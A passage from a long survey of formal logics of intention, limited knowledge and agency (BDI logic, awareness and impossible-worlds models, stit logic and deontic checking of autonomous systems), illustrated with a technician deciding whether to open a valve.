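Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire (BDI stands for the three). Each possible world in their logic is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. She has one set of worlds for her beliefs, one for her goals and one for her intentions. BEL(φ), GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) mean that φ is true in every world of the corresponding set. The logic can then describe agents who give up intentions under different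 conditions:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops it if she stops believing it is possible.
- An open-minded agent also drops it if it is no longer one of her goals.

Rao and Georgeff assume that every agent eventually drops every intention. Since a blindly committed agent drops an intention only when she believes she has succeeded, she must eventually believe she has succeeded. If her beliefs are always true, she will succeed. Rao and Georgeff point out that this result holds whether or not she acts on her intentions. The assumptions exclude every future in which she keeps trying and failing. They prove a more useful theorem for a single-minded agent who does only what she intends and doesn't lose the relevant beliefs as she acts.

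These logics also have to distinguish what an agent intends from what she merely expects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. If she did, she would refuse an anaesthetic because it would interfere with her plan, and she would look for another way to feel pain if the filling turned out to be painless.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, every world compatible with an agent's goals is also compatible with her beliefs. If she wants the dentist to fill her tooth and believes that the filling will hurt, then every world compatible with her goals contains pain, so pain becomes a goal too. Cohen and Levesque say their agents can avoid intending side effects, because an intention requires a goal that persists. Rao and Georgeff reply that this works only if the agent at some point stops believing that the filling will hurt.

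Rao and Georgeff reverse the requirement. Every belief world must contain a goal world, in the form of the same tree with some branches removed, but there can be further goal worlds that match no belief world. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. The filling then happens in every goal world and the pain does not, so

GOAL(filling) and BEL(filling always brings pain) and not GOAL(pain)

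is consistent. The solution is slightly odd, since it relies on a world that the patient believes is impossible. It also has a cost, which Rao and Georgeff acknowledge in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*. Bratman held that it is irrational to intend something while believing you won't do it, but not to intend it without believing that you will. Their logic captures only a weak form of this asymmetry.

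The solution also doesn't help with consequences that follow by logic alone. A logical truth holds in every world, so the agent believes it, has it as a goal and intends it. She also intends everything that follows logically from what she intends. Rao and Georgeff admit that their logic, like most possible-worlds logics, has the problem of logical omniscience.

Watson's bomb shows how strange the result is. Suppose Moriarty's problem is whether a sentence S is a logical truth, and that it is. Watson intends to answer correctly, which we can write as

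(S and he answers "yes") or (not-S and he answers "no").

Because S is true in every world, this is logically equivalent to "he answers 'yes'", so Watson intends to answer "yes". By another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent who intends a simple action performs it. Watson therefore gives the right answer just by intending to, without having worked it out.

### Sticking to a plan against present preferences

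Bratman's theory also faces the objection to resolute choice raised in the discussion of money pumps. Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, from the late 1990s, discusses a pianist who has dinner with a friend before each performance. A second glass of wine would spoil her playing, so she plans to have only one. At dinner she temporarily prefers to have the second glass. If she refuses it, she seems to act against her preference at the time.

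Part of Bratman's answer is that people usually follow their plans without reconsidering them. Not reconsidering is rational if it comes from a reasonable habit, even if that habit sometimes leads to a worse choice. But this doesn't help once the pianist has asked herself whether to have another glass. As the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued about rules, the usefulness of a habit doesn't show that following it is best on a particular occasion.

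Bratman proposed a no-regret condition for such cases. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, describes it as an alternative to two simpler views. Under sophistication, the agent follows her present ranking, so the pianist drinks the wine. Resolution can hold her to a plan she now has good reason to abandon. Bratman asks how she will see the choice when the plan is over. The pianist should refuse the wine, because afterwards she would be glad she had refused and would regret having drunk it.

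Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how this differs from resolution. Someone will receive a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She gets the money before she is due to drink, and keeps it whether or not she does. On the no-regret condition, she has no reason to drink the toxin, because she would later be glad that she hadn't. Knowing this, she may be unable to form the intention and win the money.

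The condition gives sensible answers, but it is less clear why the pianist's preferences after the concert should overrule those at dinner. If she already cares at dinner about how she will feel later, her ranking should reflect that. Bratman later appealed to a concern with governing one's own life over time, but an agent could lack this concern without being inconsistent. We therefore need evidence that an agent will keep its plans, and can't assume it will just because it is rational.

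### Plans and safe action

An agent that keeps its plans is easier to predict. Without a plan, the technician with a fragmented memory acts differently at the valve depending on whether a colleague asks about a certain relay. If she has adopted a plan to keep the valve closed until she has traced the wiring, and only a finished trace can override it, she will shut down whether or not the colleague asks. We can predict this without knowing what might remind her of what. If the colleague does ask, keeping the plan lowers her expected utility by 13.99, calculated with her new credences.

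Standing commitments also let an agent check new proposals quickly. "Never open an untraced valve" rules out an act without calculating its effects. "Never cut power to the cooling pumps" is harder to apply, because it may take an hour with the diagram to discover that opening the valve would cut the power. A quick check against this second rule would not rule out opening the valve. A proof in Rao and Georgeff's logic might not reveal this failure, since their agent already knows every consequence of the diagram.

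Commitments can also end too soon or last too long. Rao and Georgeff assume that agents eventually drop every intention, which would include a permanent commitment to keep a valve closed, though they note that one could restrict the assumption to intentions to act. A commitment lasts too long if a technician traces the wiring, plans to open a valve, and then ignores signs that someone has since rewired the plant.

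An override can treat these dangers differently. On the technician's utilities, she loses at most 15 by wrongly sticking to a plan to shut down, but can lose 995 by wrongly sticking to a plan to open the valve. If a recheck lowers her utility by 1 and would reveal any danger, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 in 995. So even a weak warning should suspend a plan to open the valve, but she should need a much stronger one to reconsider a plan to keep it closed.

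## Logics of knowledge for limited reasoners

Logicians usually define knowledge in the way Rao and Georgeff define belief, as truth in every world of a certain set. A possible world settles whether each sentence is true or false and obeys all the laws of logic. If Kφ means that the agent knows φ, then

Kφ is true if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible.

Let d be the full description of the wiring in the technician's diagram, and let h be "opening the valve is harmless". Suppose that d entails h.

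1. She knows d, so d is true in every world she considers possible.
2. Since d entails h, h is true in every possible world where d is true.
3. So h is true in every world she considers possible, which means that she knows h.

By similar reasoning, she knows every logical truth, so she is logically omniscient. Jaakko Hintikka noticed and named this problem in 1962. It also matters in practice, because an eavesdropper who knew all the consequences of what she knew could factor any number. The logic therefore could not describe a code that is secure because factoring is hard.

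Rasmussen (2015) points out in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* that a solution to the problem of logical omniscience should still leave agents moderately good at logic. But requiring each world to contain the easy consequences of whatever it already contains would bring omniscience back through chains of easy steps.

### Awareness

One repair keeps the definition of K but treats it as implicit knowledge, meaning what follows from the agent's information whether or not she has noticed. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, introduced a logic of this kind and published the full version in 1988. Each world w comes with a set A(w) of the sentences the agent is aware of there. Explicit knowledge, written X, is implicit knowledge plus awareness:

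Xφ is true at w if Kφ is true at w and φ is in A(w).

We can describe the technician with a single world, where d and h are both true, and an awareness set that contains d but not h. She then knows the diagram explicitly, but knows only implicitly that the valve is harmless.

Whether this description is good depends on what awareness means. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, mention two readings. An agent may be aware of a sentence if she is familiar with all its basic terms, or if she can compute whether it is true within a given time. Only the second reading gives the right result here. On the first, the technician is aware of h, because she is deciding whether to open the valve, so the definition wrongly implies that she explicitly knows h.

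Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, make this objection with a geometry exam. Two students have learned the same theorems, and the exam asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. One doesn't have the exterior angle theorem in mind and can't finish the proof. But she knows the answer implicitly and the question makes her aware of it, so by the 1988 definition she knows it explicitly.

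Under their stricter definition, an agent explicitly knows φ if she is aware of φ and φ is true in every world she can reach by repeating two moves. She first moves to a world that looks the same to her because it differs only in matters she is not thinking about. She then moves to any world that she could not tell apart from that one even if she were thinking about everything.

This fits the technician who has forgotten a relay. Let r be the detail about the relay, and consider three worlds:

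| World | Relay detail r | Opening is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | True | True |
| v | False | True |
| u | False | False |

With everything in mind, she could tell w from v and u, but not v from u. If she isn't thinking about the relay, w and v look the same to her, and from v she can reach u, where opening is harmful. She therefore doesn't explicitly know that opening is harmless. If a colleague asks about the relay, w no longer looks like v, and she immediately knows explicitly that opening is harmless.

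The definition doesn't help if she has every wire and relay in mind but hasn't traced the connections, because it implies that she explicitly knows every consequence she is aware of, including h. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave such cases out, and give the example of a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate.

### Impossible worlds

Hintikka and Veikko Rantala developed a different repair in the 1970s and 1980s. They let the agent consider worlds that break the laws of logic. Each impossible world v has a list C(v), which may contain any sentences at all, and

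φ is true at an impossible world v if φ is in C(v).

An agent still knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible, but some of those worlds may now be impossible. Suppose the technician considers two worlds possible, w and v. In w, d and h are true. In v, d and not-h are true, which is impossible because d entails h. She knows the diagram (d) because d is true in both worlds, but she doesn't know that the valve is harmless (h) because h is true only in w.

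In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare the awareness and impossible-worlds models using someone who can't tell whether a large number is prime. If it is prime, an awareness model needs only one world, where the number is prime, and leaves "it is prime" out of her awareness set. She doesn't know it is prime because she can't do the calculation. In an impossible-worlds model, she doesn't know because she thinks the number might be composite, which seems closer to how she would describe her own situation.

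The difficulty is choosing which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest listing every combination of answers to the questions the agent cares about, then removing those that fail some simple test. If the questions are whether each of ten numbers is prime, the full list has 1,024 worlds. A quick test removes any world where 3 is composite but keeps worlds with either answer for a number with millions of digits. As with Hacking's personal possibilities, fewer worlds remain as the agent calculates more.

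### Algorithmic knowledge

If we know how an agent works things out, we can define her knowledge by her method. In algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994, an algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each sentence, and

Kφ is true if the algorithm answers "Yes" to φ.

The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. If the technician traces ten connections and then gives up, her algorithm returns "?" for h.

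Researchers use this approach to analyse security protocols. In a standard model due to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, an attacker can split an intercepted message into parts and decrypt anything it has the key for, but can't break the encryption. The attacker counts as knowing a message if a search algorithm finds a way to extract it by these steps.

The approach is less useful if we don't know what method the reasoner uses. For example, we may want to know whether an eavesdropper has read a message but have no idea how the eavesdropper would decrypt it. Halpern and Pucella recommend an awareness model for such cases. The message is in the eavesdropper's awareness set in some worlds and not in others, and we can assign a probability to each group of worlds.

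### What the approaches can express

Halpern and Pucella compare awareness, impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge with the simplest approach, which lists the sentences an agent knows. Without probabilities, all four can describe the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences.

The proof for awareness models uses an agent who considers no world possible. Since there are no such worlds, every sentence is true in all of them, so she implicitly knows everything and her awareness set alone determines what she explicitly knows. If we require her to consider at least one genuinely possible world, the sentences she knows must be consistent with one another in awareness and impossible-worlds models, but the other two approaches still allow her to know contradictions.

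Probability makes a larger difference, since an agent must consider at least one world possible to assign any probabilities. In an awareness model, the probabilities are assigned to logically possible worlds, so they obey all the usual laws. Logically equivalent sentences therefore have equal probability, whether or not the agent is aware of the equivalence. She may not know that their probabilities are equal, but she can't explicitly know that they differ. In an impossible-worlds model, equivalent sentences can have different probabilities.

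For the technician, the two models lead to opposite choices:

| | Awareness | Impossible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds she considers possible | One, with d and h | Two, one with d and h, one with d and not-h |
| Does she know the diagram? | Yes, explicitly | Yes |
| Does she know the valve is harmless? | Only implicitly | No |
| Probability that it is harmless | 1 | 0.95, if the first world has that weight |
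| Expected utility of opening | 10 | −40.5 |
| Expected utility of shutting down | −5 | −5 |

The awareness model correctly describes what she doesn't know, but if we calculate with its probabilities, we conclude that she should open the valve. Halpern and Pucella accept these probabilities as objective. She shuts down because these probabilities do not represent her own uncertainty.

Impossible worlds also allow absurd probabilities. The probabilities of h and not-h can add up to more than 1 if some world contains both, or to less than 1 if some world contains neither. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only general restriction on a single sentence's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1, so the technician's probabilities are sensible only because we gave her sensible worlds.

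### Deriving explicit knowledge from a process

A common objection to awareness sets is that they can fit any behaviour. If someone knows that it is sunny and windy but not that it is sunny, we can put "it is sunny and windy" in her awareness set and leave out "it is sunny". Halpern and Pucella's result about finite lists confirms that the unrestricted logic rules out no such case. It has no laws about explicit knowledge beyond those of ordinary propositional logic, so it can't explain why she missed a consequence or predict what she will notice next.

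One reply is to derive awareness from something we can examine. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) starts from a belief base, a stored list of sentences. The agent explicitly believes the sentences on the list. She implicitly believes whatever is true in every state that fits the agents' shared background information and makes the whole list true. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song 2022) adds that she is aware of a sentence if all its basic terms appear somewhere on the list.

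Suppose the technician's list contains facts about the wiring, including "if the relay is closed, opening is harmless", but not "opening is harmless" itself. She is aware of "opening is harmless" because it occurs in one of her beliefs, and she believes it implicitly but not explicitly. This approach therefore also avoids Kubono and Tojo's objection.

We can check a computer program's list by reading its memory, but we have to infer a person's list from behaviour, so the original objection still applies to people. The list also doesn't determine what an agent will work out next.

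To describe that, Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016), in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, model changes in explicit belief. Their agent has background knowledge in long-term memory, which is closed under logical consequence, and explicit beliefs in working memory, which need not be. She can perceive a fact, forget one, join two beliefs with "and", or draw an inference. If Bφ means that she explicitly believes φ, the rule for inference is

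if Bφ and K(φ → ψ), then after she infers ψ from φ, Bψ.

Suppose the diagram in the technician's long-term memory implies that opening the valve is harmless if a switch is in position 2. When she looks at the switch, she forms the explicit belief that it is in position 2. The rule is in her long-term memory, but she doesn't believe that opening the valve is harmless until she draws the inference. Unlike an awareness set, this model specifies which mental act she has yet to perform.

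The logic doesn't measure how hard an inference is. Her background knowledge already contains every consequence of the diagram, so she can make the inference in one step even if tracing the wiring would take an hour. The example also needs a premise that she perceives, rather than one from her background knowledge. Balbiani and colleagues represent a belief by the set of worlds where it is true, and everything she knows in the background is true in all the worlds she considers possible, so the same set represents all of it. If she explicitly believed one background fact, such as the diagram, she would explicitly believe them all.

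*A dynamic epistemic logic for resource-bounded agents* (Solaki 2019) comes closer to measuring the effort. Its logic combines impossible worlds with actions for learning, forgetting and applying inference rules, and it tracks which rules the agent has and how much cognitive capacity she has left. In a model like this, the technician could fail to rule out the impossible world where the valve is harmful because she lacks the capacity to do so. The design draws on evidence about how well people reason deductively, which gives a theorist less freedom to fit the model to one person's mistakes.

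### Limits on depth and budget

Other logics limit agents in ways that don't affect the technician's problem. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, limit how many layers of "knows that" an agent can handle. "The valve is closed" has depth 0, "Ann knows that the valve is closed" has depth 1, and "Bob knows that Ann knows that the valve is closed" has depth 2. An agent knows φ if

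- φ is true in every world she considers possible, and
- her own depth is at least the depth of φ.

The technician knows that the valve is harmless even if her depth is 0, because neither the wiring nor the valve's harmlessness involves anyone's knowledge. The limit matters when people have to reason about each other's knowledge. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then keeps asking whether any child knows if their own forehead is muddy. Arthaud and Rinard prove that, with k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least k − 1 and know that she does.

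Announcements can also use up depth. A child told something of depth 2 has two fewer layers left for reasoning about its effects, and a child whose depth is less than 2 doesn't take in the announcement. Others who don't know her depth may not know what she has learned, which would matter for a safety procedure that relies on everyone hearing a warning.

*Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) describes agents who reason perfectly but must spend resources to get new information. In one example, two countries have 15 and 10 units of resources, and a telescope would answer their question. Building it takes 30 units in the first country and 20 in the second. Neither country has enough alone, but they can contribute 10 units each and build it in the second. The logic would suit a technician who had to buy the diagram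 but, once she had it, would know at once whether the valve was harmless.

### Computational cost

A basic task in these logics is to determine whether a description is consistent, that is, whether some model makes it true. Some of the problems below are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, which have no fast general solution if P ≠ NP.

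| Logic | Difficulty of checking consistency |
|---|---|
| Awareness or impossible worlds, one agent | NP-complete, with or without probabilities |
| Belief bases (Lorini; Lorini and Song) | PSPACE-complete |
| Bounded depth, two or more agents (Arthaud and Rinard) | PSPACE-complete |
| Steps of perception and inference (Balbiani and colleagues) | Solvable by an algorithm |
| Paying for information (Dolgorukov and colleagues) | Solvable by an algorithm |
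| Knowing that one is unaware of something (Halpern and Rêgo) | No algorithm works in every case |

The complexity results measure the computation needed to check a description of an agent, not the computation the agent does. For one agent, checking whether a description is consistent stays in the same complexity class as for ordinary propositional logic, even with awareness or impossible worlds added. The problem becomes much harder in the last row, where an agent can know that there is some fact she is unaware of without knowing which. Halpern and Rêgo's example is a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist because the specialist will think of treatments that the doctor would not.

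### Acting only on explicit knowledge

Suppose the technician follows the rule "open the valve only if you explicitly know that it is harmless". In the 1988 logic, we can prove that she will never open a harmful valve. Explicit knowledge requires implicit knowledge, so h must be true in every world she considers possible. If the actual world is one of them, opening the valve is harmless. The proof works whatever her awareness set contains. If we have specified the set wrongly, we may mispredict how often she shuts down a harmless valve, but she will still never open a harmful one. With algorithmic knowledge, the proof requires a sound algorithm. With impossible worlds, it requires that she still consider the actual world possible, and a mistaken calculation could lead her to rule it out.

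She also has to recognise when she lacks explicit knowledge. In Kubono and Tojo's logic, if she is aware of something but doesn't explicitly know it, she explicitly knows that she doesn't. Real people are less reliable, and how they fail depends on the kind of ignorance they have. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, distinguish three kinds. Suppose that opening the valve is in fact harmful, and that the technician understands what this means.

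- She is ignorant whether it is harmful if it is harmful in some worlds she considers possible and harmless in others.
- Its being harmful is an unknown truth for her if it is harmful but she considers some world possible where it is not.
- She is disbelievingly ignorant if it is harmful but is harmless in every other world she considers possible.

A technician who is ignorant whether the valve is harmful has a reason to shut down. A disbelievingly ignorant technician, who wrongly believes the valve is harmless, feels no doubt, so she may open it thinking she is following the rule.

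Kubyshkina and Petrolo also cover people who don't grasp the topic at all. Such people have the first two kinds of ignorance but cannot have the third. They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England, who could consider whether England would avoid a war with France but had no concept of a nuclear war. He could therefore be ignorant of "England will avoid war with France, and will or will not avoid nuclear war with France", even though he was not ignorant of the logically equivalent "England will avoid war with France".

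This blocks logical omniscience only where a concept is missing. The technician has all the concepts she needs, so if the diagram is true in every world she considers possible and those worlds obey logic, she counts as knowing whether the valve is harmful. To describe her uncertainty, we would still have to add impossible worlds. But a missing concept could be more dangerous than an unfinished calculation. If she has never heard of a certain kind of failure, she can't ask whether the diagram rules it out, and her only protection may be to know, like the family doctor, that there are things she hasn't thought of.

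## Logics of action and of what an agent can knowingly do

Logics of knowledge can describe what the technician knows about the valve, but not what she can bring about by her own choice. Suppose a colleague could start a pump at the moment she opens the valve. The outcome then depends on both their choices, and she controls only her own. Stit logic, named for its basic operator "sees to it that", describes this kind of partial control. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed it in a series of papers and a book published in 2001.

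### Moments, histories and choices

A stit model is a tree of moments. Each moment has only one past but may have many possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups, called choice cells. By choosing an option, the agent limits the future to the histories in one cell. Chance and other agents determine which of those histories happens.

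What an agent is doing at a moment depends on the history, so sentences are true or false at a moment m and a history h together, written m/h. The two main operators are:

- □φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ that passes through m.
- [i]φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same choice cell of agent i as h.

□φ means that φ is settled, whatever anyone now does, and ◇φ means that φ is still possible. [i]φ means that agent i sees to it that φ. The models must allow every combination of the agents' choices, so no agent can remove another's option at the moment of choosing.

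Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, gives an example in which ensuring a result differs from allowing it. A new factory will dump a pollutant into a river, and a factory upstream already dumps up to 60 grams a day. The fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams. If the new factory dumps 40 grams or less, it ensures that the fish survive. If it dumps more than 40 but no more than 100, it only leaves their survival possible. A rule that permits any amount "as long as the fish is not killed" could mean any amount that ensures survival or any amount that leaves it possible. On the looser reading, both factories could dump 60 grams, obey the rule and kill the fish. A guarantee of safety therefore requires that the agent ensure the result, written [i]φ.

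### Ability and obligation

An agent has the ability to bring about φ if one of her options guarantees it:

◇[i]φ

This is stronger than ◇φ. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other. Each can keep to their own left or right.

| | Kai keeps left | Kai keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Jade keeps left | They pass safely | They collide |
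| Jade keeps right | They collide | They pass safely |

Jade's choice cells are the rows and Kai's are the columns. A safe pass is possible, but neither of them is able to ensure it alone.

In 2001 the philosopher John Horty added obligations to stit logic by giving each history a value. One option dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, all its outcomes are at least as good as all the outcomes of the other option, and the reverse does not hold. An option is optimal if no other option dominates it. When an agent has finitely many options,

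⊙[i]φ is true if φ is true on every history in every optimal option of agent i.

This means that agent i ought to see to it that φ. Suppose passing safely has a value of 1 and a collision has a value of 0. Neither side of the road dominates the other, so Jade has no obligation to keep to either. If she can also pull off the road, which has a value of 1 whatever Kai does, that option dominates both of the others, so she ought to take it. But if pulling off takes a little time, lowering its value to 0.99, it no longer dominates them and the obligation disappears. This is true however likely Kai is to be on the wrong side, because dominance does not use probabilities.

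Lyon and van Berkel instead assume a law that cyclists must keep left, and mark the outcomes that comply with it as ideal. If both cyclists obey, they pass safely. Yet Jade has no obligation to avoid a collision, because one of her ideal outcomes is a collision in which Kai is on the wrong side. Proving that she meets all her obligations would therefore not prove that she is safe.

### The hidden coin

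Horty also devised puzzles about agents who lack information, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) describe in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. In one, someone places a coin on a table and hides it. A second person may bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet.

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | €10 | €0 |
| Bet on tails | €0 | €10 |
| Don't bet | €0 | €0 |

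The coin is already in place when she chooses, and betting on the side it shows is certain to win. Whichever side that is, she has an option that guarantees a win, so ◇[i]win is true. She knows this, so K◇[i]win is also true. But she does not know which option it is. She has the causal ability to win but lacks the epistemic ability, which is the ability to win knowingly.

The dominance account of obligation does not capture this difference. Only the correct bet is optimal, so she ought to win. She knows that she ought to win, but knowing this does not help her choose a bet.

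Changing the payoff for not betting creates further problems. If it is €5, the correct bet is still the only optimal option, so she knows that she ought to gamble, even though declining would guarantee her €5. If it is €10, declining is as good as winning and carries no risk, but the correct bet is also optimal, so she has no obligation to decline.

### Action types and knowingly doing

A natural way to express epistemic ability is ◇K[i]φ, which means that the agent has an option such that, in taking it, she would know that she was seeing to it that φ. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) takes another approach. In its models, an agent can have knowledge about which moment she is at, but none about which option she is taking. When she bets on heads, she doesn't know that she is doing so, even if she can see that the coin shows heads. ◇K[i]win is therefore false whether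 or not she can see the coin.

Horty and Pacuit solve this by adding action types. "Betting on heads" is a type that covers one particular action at the moment where the coin shows heads and another at the moment where it shows tails. An agent has the epistemic ability to bring about φ if some type of action available to her leads to φ at every moment she can't rule out. If she can see that the coin shows heads, she has the epistemic ability to win, because she can bet on heads. If the coin is hidden, she lacks that ability, because each bet wins at one of the two moments and loses at the other.

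In Jan Broersen's account, which doesn't need action types, an agent knowingly sees to φ if K[i]φ is true. This works if we let agents know what they are doing, so that someone who can't see the coin can still tell that she is betting on heads. ◇K[i]win is then true exactly when she can see the coin. We can convert any of Horty and Pacuit's models into one of this kind by letting the agent distinguish two situations whenever her action types in them differ. The two approaches then agree on which results she can knowingly bring about, as long as the results do not themselves involve knowledge.

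The second approach uses only standard operators, which makes the logic easier to study. Its supporters also object that giving two actions the same label does not explain why they are of the same type. But the conversion relies on those labels, so anyone building a model still has to decide which actions seem the same to the agent. This is easier when the agent is a machine, because we can count two actions as the same if the program issues the same command.

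Horty and Pacuit also assume that agents have the same types of action available at any moments they can't tell apart. This rules out the case of a technician who is unsure whether the valve is jammed. It remains open whether ◇K[i]φ is a good definition of ability for her.

### Obligations based on information and belief

To deal with the obligations in the coin puzzles, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen distinguish Horty's objective ought from a subjective ought, which compares options across every moment the agent can't rule out. One option then dominates another only if it does at least as well wherever the coin is. In the original puzzle, not betting never does better than either bet and sometimes does worse, so the agent subjectively ought to bet, but it is no longer true that she ought to win. She has no obligation either way if declining pays €5, and she ought to decline if it pays €10.

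Subjective oughts often don't settle what an agent should do, because they don't use probabilities either. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add a third ought that uses them. Their example is an anaesthetist whose patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. The patient has eaten, but a mistake in the chart suggests otherwise.

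| | Patient has not eaten | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Objectively, she ought to refuse. Subjectively, she has no obligation, since neither option dominates. For the third ought, we calculate the expected utility of each option L:

EU(L) = the sum, over the histories h that L could lead to at any moment she can't rule out, of P(h) · Value(h)

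where P(h) is her credence in h, given her information and her choice of L. She ought to see to whatever is true on all the histories that the best options could lead to. If she has credence 0.9 that the patient has not eaten, giving the anaesthetic is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she ought to give it. The patient dies, but she has done what she ought to have done given her beliefs, which is a good reason to excuse her.

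This ought improves on the standard model in one respect. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen treat conditional probabilities as basic, so an agent can still have sensible credences after learning something to which she gave zero credence, which conditionalisation in the standard model doesn't allow.

Otherwise, the logic restores most of the standard model. The agent has coherent probabilities, and since every history obeys the laws of logic, she is certain of every logical consequence of what she knows. She finds the best option without effort. She always knows what she ought to do in this third sense, as the anaesthetist plausibly does.

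The logic handles the anaesthetist's missing fact about the patient well, but not the case of the technician, who has all the facts but has not finished working out what they imply. If her diagram implies that opening the valve is harmless, then it is harmless at every moment she can't rule out. Opening is therefore worth 10 and shutting down −5, so according to the logic she ought to open the valve and knows that she ought to.

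### Knowingly safe actions

We can now state what it means for an agent's action to be knowingly safe:

K[i](no accident)

The agent knows that she is seeing to it that there is no accident. She can act in this way if ◇K[i](no accident) is true. The formula requires more than knowledge that the valve is harmless under normal conditions, because the action must prevent an accident whatever anyone else does at the same time.

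In some stit logics, including the 2021 logic, agents never know what others are choosing at the same moment. So if an agent knows that there will be no accident, she is seeing to it herself. This assumption is suitably cautious for a guarantee, but it means that when the technician's safety depends on a reliable colleague leaving the pump off, she can never know that she is safe.

The greater difficulty is the knowledge operator, which makes the technician logically omniscient. If the diagram implies that opening the valve causes no accident, whatever anyone else does, then K[i](no accident) is true when she opens it. She counts as knowing that opening is safe even if she has never looked at the relevant wires. To avoid this, we can replace K with the operator X for explicit knowledge, which also requires her to have worked the result out:

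X[i](no accident)

Suppose opening is in fact harmless, and she has already worked out that shutting down is safe.

| | Opening before tracing the wiring | Opening after tracing it | Shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| [i](no accident) | True | True | True |
| K[i](no accident) | True | True | True |
| X[i](no accident) | False | True | True |

Only the last row distinguishes a reckless technician from a careful one. The choice of operator also affects blame. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) separates causal responsibility, which an agent has for anything she brings about, from informational responsibility, which also requires that she act knowingly. If the diagram implies that opening the valve will cause an accident, and the technician opens it without tracing the wiring, K[i](accident) is true. She has then knowingly caused the accident under the ordinary operator, but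 only caused it under X, though we might still blame her for not checking.

### What computers can check

Computer scientists have automated parts of stit logic. An early system by Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, published in 2005, could check proofs in Horty's logic but had no search procedure that was sure to finish. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm always finishes, either with a proof of the formula it is given or with a model in which the formula is false. It applies the rules of proof backwards, breaking the formula into simpler parts, and checks for loops. They show how to use it to work out an agent's duties from a list of facts and obligations, and to test whether a choice complies with them and whether she can meet them all together.

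The search can be slow. For stit logics with several agents, even without obligations, no algorithm can decide every formula in polynomial time. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may not suit decisions that must be made quickly. Their logic also has no knowledge operator, so their algorithm can show that a choice complies with a rule but not that the agent could have known this.

Other researchers check a given model of a machine. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) represents the machine as an automaton with weighted transitions between states. The automaton's possible runs form a stit tree, which lets designers check whether the machine has the right obligations before they build a controller to meet them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) gives an algorithm for autonomous vehicles that finds the optimal actions and tests whether every run that follows them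 satisfies a given formula. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) writes a stit operator and agents' obligations in machine-readable code, as a step towards automating legal rules.

In these models, obligations come from values. If the weights make speeding through a junction optimal, the car has no obligation to slow down. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) therefore separates the machine's task from its obligations. The agent learns to maximise a reward, subject to a condition such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering the hazard". The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the condition, then searches each state in turn for an action that brings more reward and passes a test of its probability of success.

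This test can accept an action that lowers the overall chance of success below the threshold, because it checks the probability of success from the state where the agent takes the new action, not from the start. Suppose a robot reaches a doorway with probability 0.9 and otherwise enters the hazard. Its current action at the doorway always leads to the goal, so its overall chance of success is 0.9. A more rewarding action at the doorway succeeds with probability 0.86, which passes the test, but taking it lowers the overall chance to 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77. Makarova and Abbas overlook such cases in their proof that every later policy meets the condition, so designers need to check the final policy separately, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

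The algorithm can also stop at a policy that no single change would improve, even though a better one exists. This happened in a small grid world with the 0.85 condition unless the algorithm sometimes tried random actions. With the best setting for random actions, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

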